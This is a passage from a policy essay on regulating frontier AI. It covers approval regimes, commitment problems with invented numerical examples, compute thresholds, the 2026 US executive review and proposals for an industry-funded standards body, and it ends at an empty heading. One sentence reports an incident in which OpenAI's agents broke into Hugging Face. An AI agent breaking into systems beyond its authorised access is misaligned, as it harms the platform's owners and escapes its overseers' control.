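The British Treasury can instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in extreme economic circumstances, and New Zealand's government can override its central bank in a crisis. An AI law might similarly let ministers overrule a refusal only if they published an order with their reasons or won a vote in the legislature. Ministers who did so would face political embarrassment and delay, though it would be difficult to set precisely how much.

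### The argument in numbers

The models describe inflation, but a small example shows that the same logic can apply to approval. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose releasing a new AI model is worth 12 to the government before counting any harm. The expected harm is 10 if the developer skipped its safety preparation and 1 if it prepared. Release is worth 8 to the developer, and preparation costs it 3. Nobody can fix a refused model in time to release it.

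| What happens | Government gets | Developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Developer prepares, government approves | 12 − 1 = 11 | 8 − 3 = 5 |
| Developer skips preparation, government approves | 12 − 10 = 2 | 8 |
| Developer prepares, government refuses | 0 | −3 |
| Developer skips preparation, government refuses | 0 | 0 |

If the government decides only at the end, it will approve an unprepared model, because approval gives it a payoff of 2 and refusal gives it 0. The developer foresees this and skips the preparation, which gives it 8 instead of 5. If a binding rule had required the government to refuse unprepared models, the developer would have got 5 for preparing and 0 for not preparing, so it would have prepared. The government would then have got 11 instead of 2, without having to refuse anyone.

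Now suppose that a regulator makes the decision and multiplies the harm by some weight. The regulator refuses the unprepared model if the weight is above 1.2, because the harm then counts for more than 12, and approves the prepared model if the weight is below 12. With any weight between 1.2 and 12, the developer prepares and the government gets 11. The range is wide, so the legislature doesn't need to find a regulator with exactly the right views. But a regulator with a weight above 12 refuses even the prepared model, so the developer has no reason to prepare and the government gets 0, which is worse than having no regulator.

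An override cost can have the same effect. Overruling the refusal of an unprepared model gains the government 2, so any cost above 2 deters it. But there are reasons to keep the cost low enough to allow some overrides. Overruling the refusal of a *prepared* model gains 11, so a cost of 5 would stop ministers from rescuing a careless developer but still let them correct a regulator who refused everything. It would also let them approve even the unprepared model if a war raised the value of release from 12 to 20, since approval would then gain 10. Developers would, however, have every reason to claim that their own case was such an emergency.

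The example so far assumes a perfect commitment, but no real commitment is perfect. Let p be the chance that the government abandons the regime after the developer has decided whether to prepare but before release, so that an unprepared model gets through. Skipping the preparation then brings the developer 8p on average, while preparing brings 5 either way. The developer prepares only if p is below 5/8, or 62.5 percent. A regime that is slightly more likely to collapse than to survive can therefore still change what developers do.

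Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, treat central banks in much the same way. In their model, the policymaker breaks its commitments with a constant probability that the public knows. A probability of zero is full commitment, and a probability of one is full discretion. For anyone designing an approval regime, asking how likely reversal is is more useful than asking whether the regime is credible. The 62.5 percent threshold falls as safety work becomes more expensive. If preparation cost the developer 6 instead of 3, the chance of reversal would have to be below 25 percent.

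The example simplifies a good deal, probably most importantly by assuming that nobody can fix a refused model in time. If the developer could repair it during a delay that reduced the government's payoff by less than 9, the government would rather refuse and wait than accept a payoff of 2, and it would need no commitment. *Certified Safe* observes that developers routinely make small training changes to counter newly discovered threats. The problem is therefore worse where preparation takes longer, as with rebuilding the training data or securing a data centre.

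The example also has only one developer, so the government has no reputation to protect, and no foreign rival releases a similar model anyway. It assumes that tests reliably show the government whether the developer prepared. The chance of reversal is fixed, although in reality a developer can try to raise it. If a developer could guarantee a reversal by spending less than 3 on lobbying, lobbying would be cheaper than safety work.

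### The race against a growing industry

*Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025), a chapter by a Stanford political economist, centres on lobbying. Callander's policymaker still wants to regulate but may no longer have the power, unlike the policymaker in Barro and Gordon's model, who loses the will to keep a promise.

For an established technology, Callander writes, the easy solution is to impose the right rules before the industry grows strong. With AI, nobody yet knows what those rules are. Laboratory tests can reveal some harms, but society learns about most of them only by using the technology, which makes the industry bigger and more politically powerful. By the time policymakers learn which rules to impose, firms may be able to block them. Callander describes this as a race between policymakers and "the rise of a new interest group".

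A large market doesn't automatically give an industry political power. Callander lists what an interest group needs: people whose votes depend on the industry, a message the public likes, money, and supporters in the places that decide elections. The cryptocurrency industry had enough money. It drew on the enormous valuations of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

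One of Callander's remedies is to separate the market from politics by giving an independent agency authority over AI early. In the United States the legislature could still overrule the agency, but the Senate's filibuster, which in practice requires 60 of 100 votes to pass most bills, would protect it from a narrow majority. Callander prefers a new agency devoted to AI because an industry may find it harder to capture, or bend to its own interests. He asks readers to imagine how finance would look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the malpractice of the 2000s rather than after it. A smaller step would be to assign AI clearly to one existing agency, so that firms cannot shop around for the friendliest. The legislature would also decide whether lawyers, economists or engineers should run the agency.

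Callander's other remedy is to shape the industry so that the sources of political power are spread across different firms. The government might, for example, keep the firms with the most money separate from those with many employees and a popular message. If AI companies then lobbied against each other, they might also reveal what they know about the technology's dangers. Callander cites his own work with H. Li, which found that policymakers struggle to get this information from firms that hope to profit.

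The chapter is a short theoretical argument, and its example from finance is a thought experiment. Callander does not estimate how quickly the industry's power is growing or how much an early agency would slow that growth. The first remedy is also awkward because the filibuster that would protect an agency makes it difficult to create one. Still, a government that waits until it knows the right standard may no longer be able to impose it, so it has reason to reverse the usual order and settle who will decide before settling what the tests will be.

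### A certification procedure

*Certified Safe* describes what such an authority might do day to day. The procedure has five phases, and the developer needs the regulator's approval to move from one to the next. A board of officials and independent machine-learning experts oversees each large project.

To get permission to train, the developer submits the model's design, its training data, the computing power it will use and its security arrangements. The developer must also predict how capable the model will be at set points during training. If the model is much more capable than predicted, the board can pause the run. Developers therefore have reason to forecast carefully, since too low a forecast risks a pause and too high a forecast means paying for unnecessary precautions.

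The proposal uses the term "certification basis" for the regulator's list of requirements for release. In aviation, these lists are very specific. For example, a two-engine airliner that has climbed 400 feet above the take-off surface must be able to keep climbing at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent. The Airbus A380 had to meet 32 special conditions as well as the standard ones. For AI, the regulator would repeat a sample of the developer's experiments, preferably without revealing which ones. An approved model would come with a document stating where and how the developer may deploy it. The regulator could later suspend or revoke the approval.

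The early gates let officials object while objecting is still easy, and the list of requirements partly binds both sides. To approve a failing model, officials would have to depart from their own written requirements, and a developer that met those requirements would have an argument against new demands. Developers also have a reason to cooperate, because today's model will soon be out of date and they will need approval for the next one.

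The procedure is not especially binding. The board makes a further overall judgement at the end, and a developer whose model fails a requirement may ask to change the planned use so that the requirement no longer applies. That change could be a sensible restriction or a way to avoid the test. A more serious problem for the case for commitment is that *Certified Safe* treats the choice of regulator as secondary. It says the scheme is equally viable whatever the age or nature of the body, and its example is an agency inside the Department of Energy. Such an agency would normally answer to a secretary whom the president can dismiss, so the procedure would need some of the protection that Rogoff and Callander describe before developers could count on it.

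### If the standard is bad

A government that binds itself to a bad standard may do worse than one that never binds itself. Critics can point to *Certified Safe*, which rates the difficulty of writing a complete list of requirements, and of proving that a model meets them, as "deep", meaning that approval can't succeed without much more work on both. Regulators may also assume that future harms will resemble past ones. The proposal would cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but it cites a forecast that the cost of training a model with the capabilities this implied in 2024 would fall from over $150 million to $1 million by 2028, so a threshold fixed in statute would soon cover the wrong models.

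Callander argues that the first companies in a market are also the first to gain political influence, and that they can lobby for standards that suit their own technical approach. Later entrants then copy that approach to avoid risk, and better ones go unexplored. An early government commitment could make this worse.

In the numerical example, the objection is right about some standards. If the standard forces the developer to spend 3 on paperwork and leaves the harm at 10, the government still gets 2 and the developer has wasted its money. If the standard fails every model, the government gets 0. But a flawed standard should be compared with discretion, which gives the government 2, rather than with an ideal rule, which gives it 11. A standard that wrongly refused half of all prepared models would still give the government 5.5 on average, as long as the developer prepares.

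The developer's decision to prepare depends on both the chance of reversal, p, and the accuracy of the tests. If the tests wrongly fail a share e of prepared models and wrongly pass a share f of unprepared ones, the developer prepares only if (1 − p) × (1 − e − f) is greater than 3/8. With a 30 percent chance of reversal and perfect tests, the left side is 0.7, so the developer prepares. With no chance of reversal and tests that are wrong a quarter of the time in each direction, it is 0.5, and the developer still prepares. With a 30 percent chance of reversal and those same error rates, it is 0.35, and the developer does not prepare. The less accurate the tests are, the lower the chance of reversal must be, but a government will also find inaccurate tests the hardest to defend.

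The case for commitment is weaker when careless release does less damage. If the harm from an unprepared model were 4 instead of 10, discretion would yield 8, and a standard that wrongly refused more than about 27 percent of prepared models would be worse than having no standard. Orphanides (1999) reached a compatible conclusion about monetary policy: when discretion brings useful flexibility, a rule is the best choice only in certain circumstances.

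The best answer to the objection is to bind some things and leave others open. A statute could fix who decides, require approval before release, and require refusal when a developer fails to show that its model is safe, while leaving the regulator free to revise the tests. This resembles the usual division between politicians and central banks. *Certified Safe* would similarly let the regulator move the computing threshold and start with broad principles, adding specific tests as it gains experience. Its account of the FDA suggests that a regulator can improve its procedure while keeping the power to refuse. The median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022.

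A government that can revise the tests can also weaken them, which is Rogoff's point about vague exceptions. In 2014 Boeing persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration to exempt the 737 MAX from one certification requirement, and it concealed what it knew about unsafe systems on the aircraft. In 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion over a fraud charge.

One safeguard would be to let the regulator relax a test only for models whose training has not yet begun. The regulator is tempted to give way when a finished model is awaiting a decision, and it has much less reason to do so if the change cannot help that model. It should still be able to tighten a test immediately, because a newly discovered danger may cause harm before the next generation of models arrives. This means it will sometimes refuse a developer that met all the earlier requirements. The law could require the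 regulator to publish its evidence in such cases, though some evidence about dangerous capabilities will be too sensitive to publish in full.

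## The case for executive discretion

A regulator that can tighten its tests at short notice, sometimes on evidence it cannot publish, already has considerable discretion. Some people would go further and let the president and his departments decide whether to approve each model, with no fixed standard. They argue that the facts change too quickly for rules to keep up, and that the government cannot share many of those facts with anyone who might write the rules.

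Between April and July 2026, officials had to deal with three new American models: Mythos, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI also presented Kimi K3. According to Quartz, it came close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and beat both on at least one independent benchmark. Regulations take much longer than a few months to write, as the unfinished reporting rule under Biden's order showed.

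The need for secrecy is another reason to give the executive discretion. Intelligence agencies know about unfixed software flaws. Publishing a detailed test of hacking ability based on that knowledge would help attackers, and developers could train their models to score just below the limit. The executive can also act in an emergency before a legislature or board has met. In June, the Commerce Department took two models offline with a single letter. Even the Center for American Progress, which attacks the administration's use of this power, accepts that the executive may need to act against a model that threatens national security, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

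How persuasive this is depends on how badly fixed standards go wrong, and the commonest standard in AI law offers a test.

### The compute threshold

Most laws that single out frontier models identify them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, and officials can check it without testing the model. The usual threshold in American measures has been 10^26 operations.

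On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had stayed under this line, including some that advanced the frontier. How much this affects each measure depends on what else can bring a model within its scope.

| Measure | Training compute | Other conditions |
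|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, rescinded) | Over 10^26, or over 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The Commerce Department could redefine the lines |
| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Over 10^26 | Training must also have cost over $100 million |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Over 10^26 | The main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
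| European Union's AI Act (2024) | Over 10^25 creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | The European Commission can designate models below the line |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | None | A classified test of cyber capabilities |

In both California bills, the conditions other than the compute threshold narrow the coverage. SB 53's duties for frontier models don't apply to a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however capable the model or rich its developer. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. The European law is more flexible because the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities or reach.

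On the same day as Kaplan's disclosure, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He added that because of this threshold, the rules did not cover the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

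The disclosure covers most, but not all, of the year's Claude models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that Anthropic's count includes the later stages of training. Another user replied that Mythos and Fable may still have exceeded the threshold. If so, the threshold would have applied to the models that most alarmed officials but not to strong models that were only slightly less capable.

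Lowering the compute threshold would help for a while. Anthropic has proposed 10^25 since June, although it believes it trains more efficiently than most rivals and so expects the change to affect it more. *Certified Safe* forecast that the cost of a given capability would fall by a factor of about 3.5 a year. If the compute needed fell at the same rate, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset less than two years of progress, or somewhat more if cheaper chips explain part of the fall in cost.

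A limit based on a different measure might not last either. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But Kaplan points out that this measure does not depend on the later stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Models develop many of the abilities that worry officials during that later stage.

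This is good evidence against permanently fixing a single number in statute, but weaker evidence for unlimited discretion, because a law can also let officials designate a model on stated grounds, as the European law does.

### How the American review works

The June order bases its review on what models can do, with no compute threshold. The White House text gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create the review, which starts with a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American agency for electronic spying, consults other officials and decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".

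If a model qualifies, its developer can choose to give the government access for 30 days, and the two jointly select trusted partners. These are organisations that receive the model before the public does, partly so they can protect important systems such as those of banks, hospitals and utilities.

The order sets no pass mark, requires no decision at the end of the 30 days, and does not specify what officials should do if they find a serious danger. The designation depends entirely on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order therefore replaces one narrow trigger with another, though the new one at least measures a dangerous capability.

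*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for American lawmakers, also identifies practical gaps. A major developer might decline to take part, 30 days might be too short to find the risks, and the order provided no new money. The briefing warns that hackers might target the federal systems that hold details of these models.

### Gold Eagle and the trusted partners

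The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where government and industry could share the software flaws they find and coordinate repairs. The White House launched it on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. At launch, it could not order a company to fix anything, and the administration had not named the agency that would run it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

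Within weeks, CNBC reported a much larger role for Gold Eagle. An unnamed source described it as a central body that would decide which partners got access to new models, and said companies would need Washington's agreement before bringing a partner into a launch. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made these choices themselves, through their early-access programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. Quartz relayed the CNBC report along with a White House official's denial, which was much like the one over GPT-5.6.

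One unnamed source is weak evidence for a power of this kind, but the question matters commercially because a bank with early access to a model can repair its systems before criminals get the same tool, while a competitor without access has to wait. By September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme as one of the most sought-after prizes in corporate America.

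### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House declined to publish it.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework who said it would exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models were less capable than the best American models at the time, and a voluntary American review had little influence over Chinese developers. But open-weight models cannot be recalled once released, so a check before release matters most for them. Kimi K3's results suggest that the capability gap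 may not justify the exemption for long.

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their complaint that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories. Officials had shown the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. A small developer that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether its next model will need a review, so it can't plan for the delay.

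The administration then put more weight on self-regulation. On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

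The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute depends on early access to American models. In December, Hashim and colleagues still treated approval before release as the administration's current approach, which suggests that the practice had outlasted the summer's emergency.

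### Licensing without a law

Critics on the left and the right call this arrangement de facto licensing. David Sacks and Adam Thierer objected to the licensing itself, while the Center for American Progress, where Conner works, is more worried that the president can impose it alone. Congress has not authorised a licensing system, the standards are secret, and a developer that gets an unfavourable answer has no set way to appeal.

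The center describes hypothetical ways a president could abuse such a system. He might give one party's organisation early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. He might delay a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested, or secretly demand changes to what a model tells its users. As evidence that such abuse could happen, the center cites the administration's record of retaliation, including the Pentagon's legal fight with Anthropic, which began months before the export controls.

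The evidence of favouritism from the summer is mixed. Officials issued a binding order against Anthropic, with which they were already in dispute, but only made a request to OpenAI. They still restricted OpenAI, so hostility to Anthropic cannot explain everything. The difference in treatment may also reflect timing, since Anthropic had already released its models and OpenAI had not. Published criteria would let outsiders judge between these explanations.

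The administration replies that it grants no approvals and that all cooperation is voluntary. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* quotes the administration's description of working "hand-in-hand with American industry", in contrast to Biden's supposedly top-down approach. The reply is accurate about the June order, which creates no duty to take part, but it doesn't address the complaint that developers fear what might happen if they refuse. The best evidence for the administration would be a leading developer that declined the review, released a highly capable model and suffered no consequences.

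Secrecy also weakens the argument from expertise. Intelligence officials may well know more about cyber threats than anyone outside government, but developers can prepare only for a standard they know something about. In the earlier numerical example, discretion failed because the developer expected approval whatever it did. A developer that cannot tell what officials want may also skip the preparation, because the effort might not change the decision.

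### Rules that depend on evidence

A middle course would set in advance how approval decisions respond to evidence, but leave officials to gather and judge that evidence. It would need published capability triggers, escape clauses with stated conditions, and a duty to give reasons.

A capability trigger ties a requirement to something a model can do. The government might announce that any model able to break into well-defended computer networks without expert help will start with a limited release. Wider release would follow once the developer shows that the model's safeguards withstand a specified level of attack. The networks and attacks used in the test could stay secret, just as schools publish a syllabus but not the exam questions. If this rule had existed in June, OpenAI would have known well before launch that a "Mythos-like" model would probably start with a small group of partners.

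Compute could still be useful as an early filter. A low compute threshold could determine who must notify the government before training, and a capability test would then determine who needs approval. Officials would also need the power to call in a model below the threshold, or the rule would have the same flaw that Kaplan's disclosure exposed.

The escape clause would cover events that nobody anticipated when writing the triggers. It might let officials suspend a release for 14 days on evidence of a new and serious danger, and require a fresh finding for any extension. It should also state what would end the suspension. Under Lohmann's override, by contrast, officials would face a penalty for departing from the rule whatever the reason, although a government could use both.

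A duty to give reasons makes the rest of the process observable. Officials would publish which trigger a model had met, what they had decided and what the developer could do about it. They could put sensitive details in a classified annex for a court or a congressional committee. The duty would achieve little if nobody read the annex, because officials can justify any decision with a sentence about national security.

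These rules have weaknesses that a compute threshold does not. A developer may dispute what a test result means, or fail to draw out a model's full abilities in testing. A trigger written for cyberattacks will miss a danger nobody thought to list. A government under pressure can also reinterpret a vague phrase such as "serious danger" more easily than a number.

### When an approver moves the bar

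*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models how an evaluator should set its standard for approving a product when a company pays for research to persuade it. Both sides see the results as they come in. The company can give up at any time, and the evaluator can approve or wait for more evidence.

The evaluator benefits from extra evidence but does not pay for the research, so it tends to wait too long. The company foresees this and gives up sooner when early results are poor, so some good products never get a full test. An evaluator that can commit does better by promising to approve at a lower standard than it would otherwise apply, because the promise keeps the company researching for longer. But once the evidence reaches the promised standard, the evaluator would rather ask for a little more.

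An example with invented numbers shows the temptation. Suppose a new AI model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model passes every test, and an unsafe one passes each test half the time. Testing stops at the first failure. Each test costs the developer 2, and approval is worth 10 to it. The government gains 10 from approving a safe model and loses 40 from approving an unsafe one.

| Passes required | Developer's expected profit | Government's expected gain if the developer takes part |
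|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 2.5 |
| 4 | −0.56 | 3.75 |

The government should promise to approve a model once it has passed three tests, because the developer will not apply if it expects to need four. But after the third pass, the government can raise its expected gain from 4.4 to 6.7 by demanding a fourth test. The developer will agree, since it has already paid for the first three and has a 17 in 18 chance of passing the fourth. If the developer expects this demand from the start, it will not apply, and the government will gain nothing.

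This is also time inconsistency, but here the government asks for too much, rather than giving way too easily as it does in the flood plain example. Which temptation is stronger depends largely on what the government loses by waiting. Ministers facing an angry industry and a foreign rival will want to approve a model, while officials who work in secret and fear blame for a disaster may keep asking for tests.

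McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, finds that the best approval standard can change with the evidence, following a plan the regulator commits to at the start. In the model, the regulator starts with a high bar. If poor results bring the company close to giving up, the regulator lowers the bar to keep the research going and doesn't raise it again if results improve. The regulator will then be tempted to raise it, but the concession works only if the company trusts that it won't.

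Neither model fits frontier AI well. Both treat the product as fixed, whereas a developer can retrain an AI system that does badly. Lowering the approval standard after worrying results would also be a poor idea when a mistaken approval could cause a catastrophe, since the regulator may then be better off if the developer gives up. Neither model includes lobbying or a president who dislikes the applicant.

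The government could limit its discretion without giving up much. Officials could promise not to demand more tests of a model that has met the published requirements unless they have new evidence of danger. The 30-day period in the June order has some of this effect, because it limits how long the government can hold a model before its developer shares it with partners. But the order does not limit what officials may ask for between that point and public release, and GPT-5.6 spent almost two weeks at that stage. Developers also cannot go to court to enforce the 30-day limit.

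## The case for an industry-funded standards body

Developers would have less reason to fear that officials will keep asking for more tests if someone outside government ran them. Some people therefore propose giving the job to a private standards body that developers would join and fund, under the supervision of a government agency. Their usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets.

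### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit corporation, but federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so expulsion puts a firm out of business. Fees on the industry fund it. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, puts its budget at $1.3 billion, almost as much as the SEC's.

Within limits that the SEC sets, FINRA writes the rules on how brokers treat customers, keep records and supervise their staff. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes first need public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA also inspects its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then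 to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

### Hassabis's plan

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in his July 14, 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. This could include foreign models and open-weight ones, which the White House framework reportedly exempts.

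The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and signs of deception, and the body would update them perhaps every quarter. At first it would consult developers when writing the tests. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass.

Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Hassabis wrote that once the tests had proved "effective and robust", "formalisation could quickly follow". A frontier model would then have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. This second stage would be pre-deployment approval, and a private body would carry out much of it. Hassabis does not say who would decide whether the tests were effective and robust.

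Rivals including Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the plan, according to Peers' *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Their support makes the plan more feasible, but it may also mean they expect the body to be lenient. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted stricter oversight by a federal agency that could block releases from its first day of operation.

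### A compulsory version and a stalled order

Thomas, a Harvard law student, had proposed a self-regulatory organisation for AI in April. His version has no voluntary stage. Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every company above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending to join the organisation. The agency would then recognise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, as the body that writes the rules. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom the agency approved.

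Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a set level on a test of biological risk. Its developer would have to submit results from further tests before deployment, and poor results would lead to more safeguards or a blocked release. If the developer released the model anyway, the body could suspend it and impose fines. If the body failed to act, the agency could sue.

The administration considered its own plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, for a new body that would answer to the SEC, according to a Bloomberg dispatch reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Considers Creating FINRA-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan in July but Trump had not yet seen it. Officials had not settled which tests the body would run or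 the SEC's exact role. They then circulated a draft executive order, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

The order might not have achieved much on its own. Securities law lets the SEC supervise organisations of brokers and exchanges, not of AI developers. A president could probably have encouraged a voluntary body, but only Congress could have made membership compulsory.

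### Why members might enforce the rule

A developer that delays a model to pass the tests loses sales if a rival skips them, so it has reason to report the rival and to object if the body makes an exception. Thomas argues that competition currently pushes developers to relax their safety practices instead. OpenAI cut its testing time, and Anthropic dropped a promise about the safety of new releases because its competitors were "blazing ahead". A rule that applied to every developer would remove that excuse.

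Members have a competitive reason to object when the body exempts one firm, but not when it relaxes the rule for all of them. Suppose each of four developers must spend 3 units on safety preparation, and a developer that skipped it would reach the market early and take sales worth 4 units from the others. The other three would oppose exempting only one firm. But if the body exempted all four, each would save 3 units and none would gain an advantage. Competition therefore gives members more reason to insist on equal treatment than on a demanding standard.

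An industry-funded body can fail to police its members, as happened with stockbrokers. In 1994 economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq exchange almost never quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. The SEC later censured FINRA's predecessor for its lax oversight of the dealers, and Thomas notes that the SEC also required seats for the public on its governing boards.

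Funding is a more straightforward advantage. The June executive order gave agencies no new funds for reviewing models. A body that collected fees could pay market salaries and plan several years ahead, whatever Congress did. However, FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can anger any one of them without endangering its budget. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, so the largest might supply a substantial share of its budget.

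A standards body should also survive a change of president. Trump ended Biden's reporting rules with one signature, but he could not have dissolved a private corporation that way. The body's authority is less secure than its existence, because if the duty to obey it came from an executive order, the next president could revoke the order. The body would keep its staff and tests but lose its power. Even under a statute, a president might appoint people to the supervising agency who reject the body's rules. How easily a president could do that depends partly on the Supreme Court's rulings on agency independence.

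### Who pays the examiner

Companies that need a favourable result would be paying the people who decide it. In the Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator. Here's How to*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call credit ratings the closest precedent. Banks that sold bonds paid agencies to rate how likely the bonds were to be repaid. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. It later downgraded 83 percent of those securities, according to the official American inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis.

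A single compulsory body on the FINRA model would be considerably safer than a market of competing evaluators. Developers could not take their business elsewhere, as a bank could when it disliked a credit rating, and the body's income need not depend on whether a particular model passed. Thomas discusses one market scheme, in which developers would choose among private bodies certified by the government and get protection from lawsuits in return. He objects that a body with few members would put little pressure on any of them and would have reason to please them.

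The laboratories could still capture a body modeled on FINRA. It would depend on them for expertise as well as money, especially while they helped write the tests. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry ones, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public members' conflicts of interest can shift over time. Thomas replies that an agency could watch a dozen developers more closely than the SEC watches thousands of brokers. He also thinks incumbents would gain little by writing rules to keep others out, because training a frontier model already costs billions. A newcomer might still hesitate to show its unreleased model to a body that its competitors fund.

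Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, accepts only a narrow role for such bodies and argues that they cannot replace public oversight. Nguyen and colleagues would instead split the work according to who pays for it:

- Neutral funders with no money from AI companies would pay for defining what counts as safe and tested.
- The industry would pay for shared testing equipment and software.
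- Institutions with a record of public service would evaluate the models. The defence research organisation RAND might work with a civil-rights group, for example.

The standards body would also create a career path for evaluators, with rules on conflicts of interest, so that people would not treat the job as a step towards working at a laboratory. A small group with security clearances would use secret intelligence to help design tests. The body would decide in advance which findings to publish, which to give only to the developer and which to classify. Allied governments and public interest groups would have reserved seats.

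This deals with capture better than a seat count does, but weakens the argument about money. If Congress is the neutral funder, the standards again depend on yearly budgets. A charitable funder could change its priorities. A compulsory levy on developers would be steadier, though the authors want no company money to influence the standards.

Their advice on testing also conflicts with the pre-release pass in Hassabis's second stage. They would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, rather than one model's results on one day, because models change after release and the science of testing is immature. The body could require both this certification and a pre-release pass, but it would have to admit that early passes provide only limited assurance.

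### Leaving, and going to court

A broker that leaves FINRA must stop trading with the public, whereas a developer that left a voluntary AI body would lose some prestige and perhaps some customers. If the body failed a developer's model during the voluntary stage, it would therefore risk losing that developer's fees and access to its later models. Nguyen and colleagues note that outside evaluators already depend on access that companies grant one release at a time. They propose a single agreement covering several years of funding and model access, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. This would make leaving slower and more visible, but someone would still have to enforce the agreement.

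Compulsory membership raises a constitutional problem, because American courts limit how much government power a private body may exercise without official supervision. In November 2024, in a case brought by the broker Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The ruling was preliminary and did not affect most of FINRA's powers. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy that a private company helps to run, because a federal agency made the final decisions.

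A related political objection is that FINRA is opaque and unaccountable. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd, but it may be our best* (2026) recalls that the outlet published a case for abolishing FINRA on those grounds a year earlier, but defends the model for AI because ordinary rulemaking is too slow.

Thomas would satisfy the courts by giving the supervising agency final authority over rules and penalties. But a refusal is less credible if the agency can reverse it, because a developer with a finished model can then appeal to officials who face the same temptation as the government on the flood plain. The private body would still be useful if it published its decisions, since officials would then have to overrule it openly. This would work much like Lohmann's override, provided that officials found overruling the body embarrassing enough to deter them.

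### The September accord

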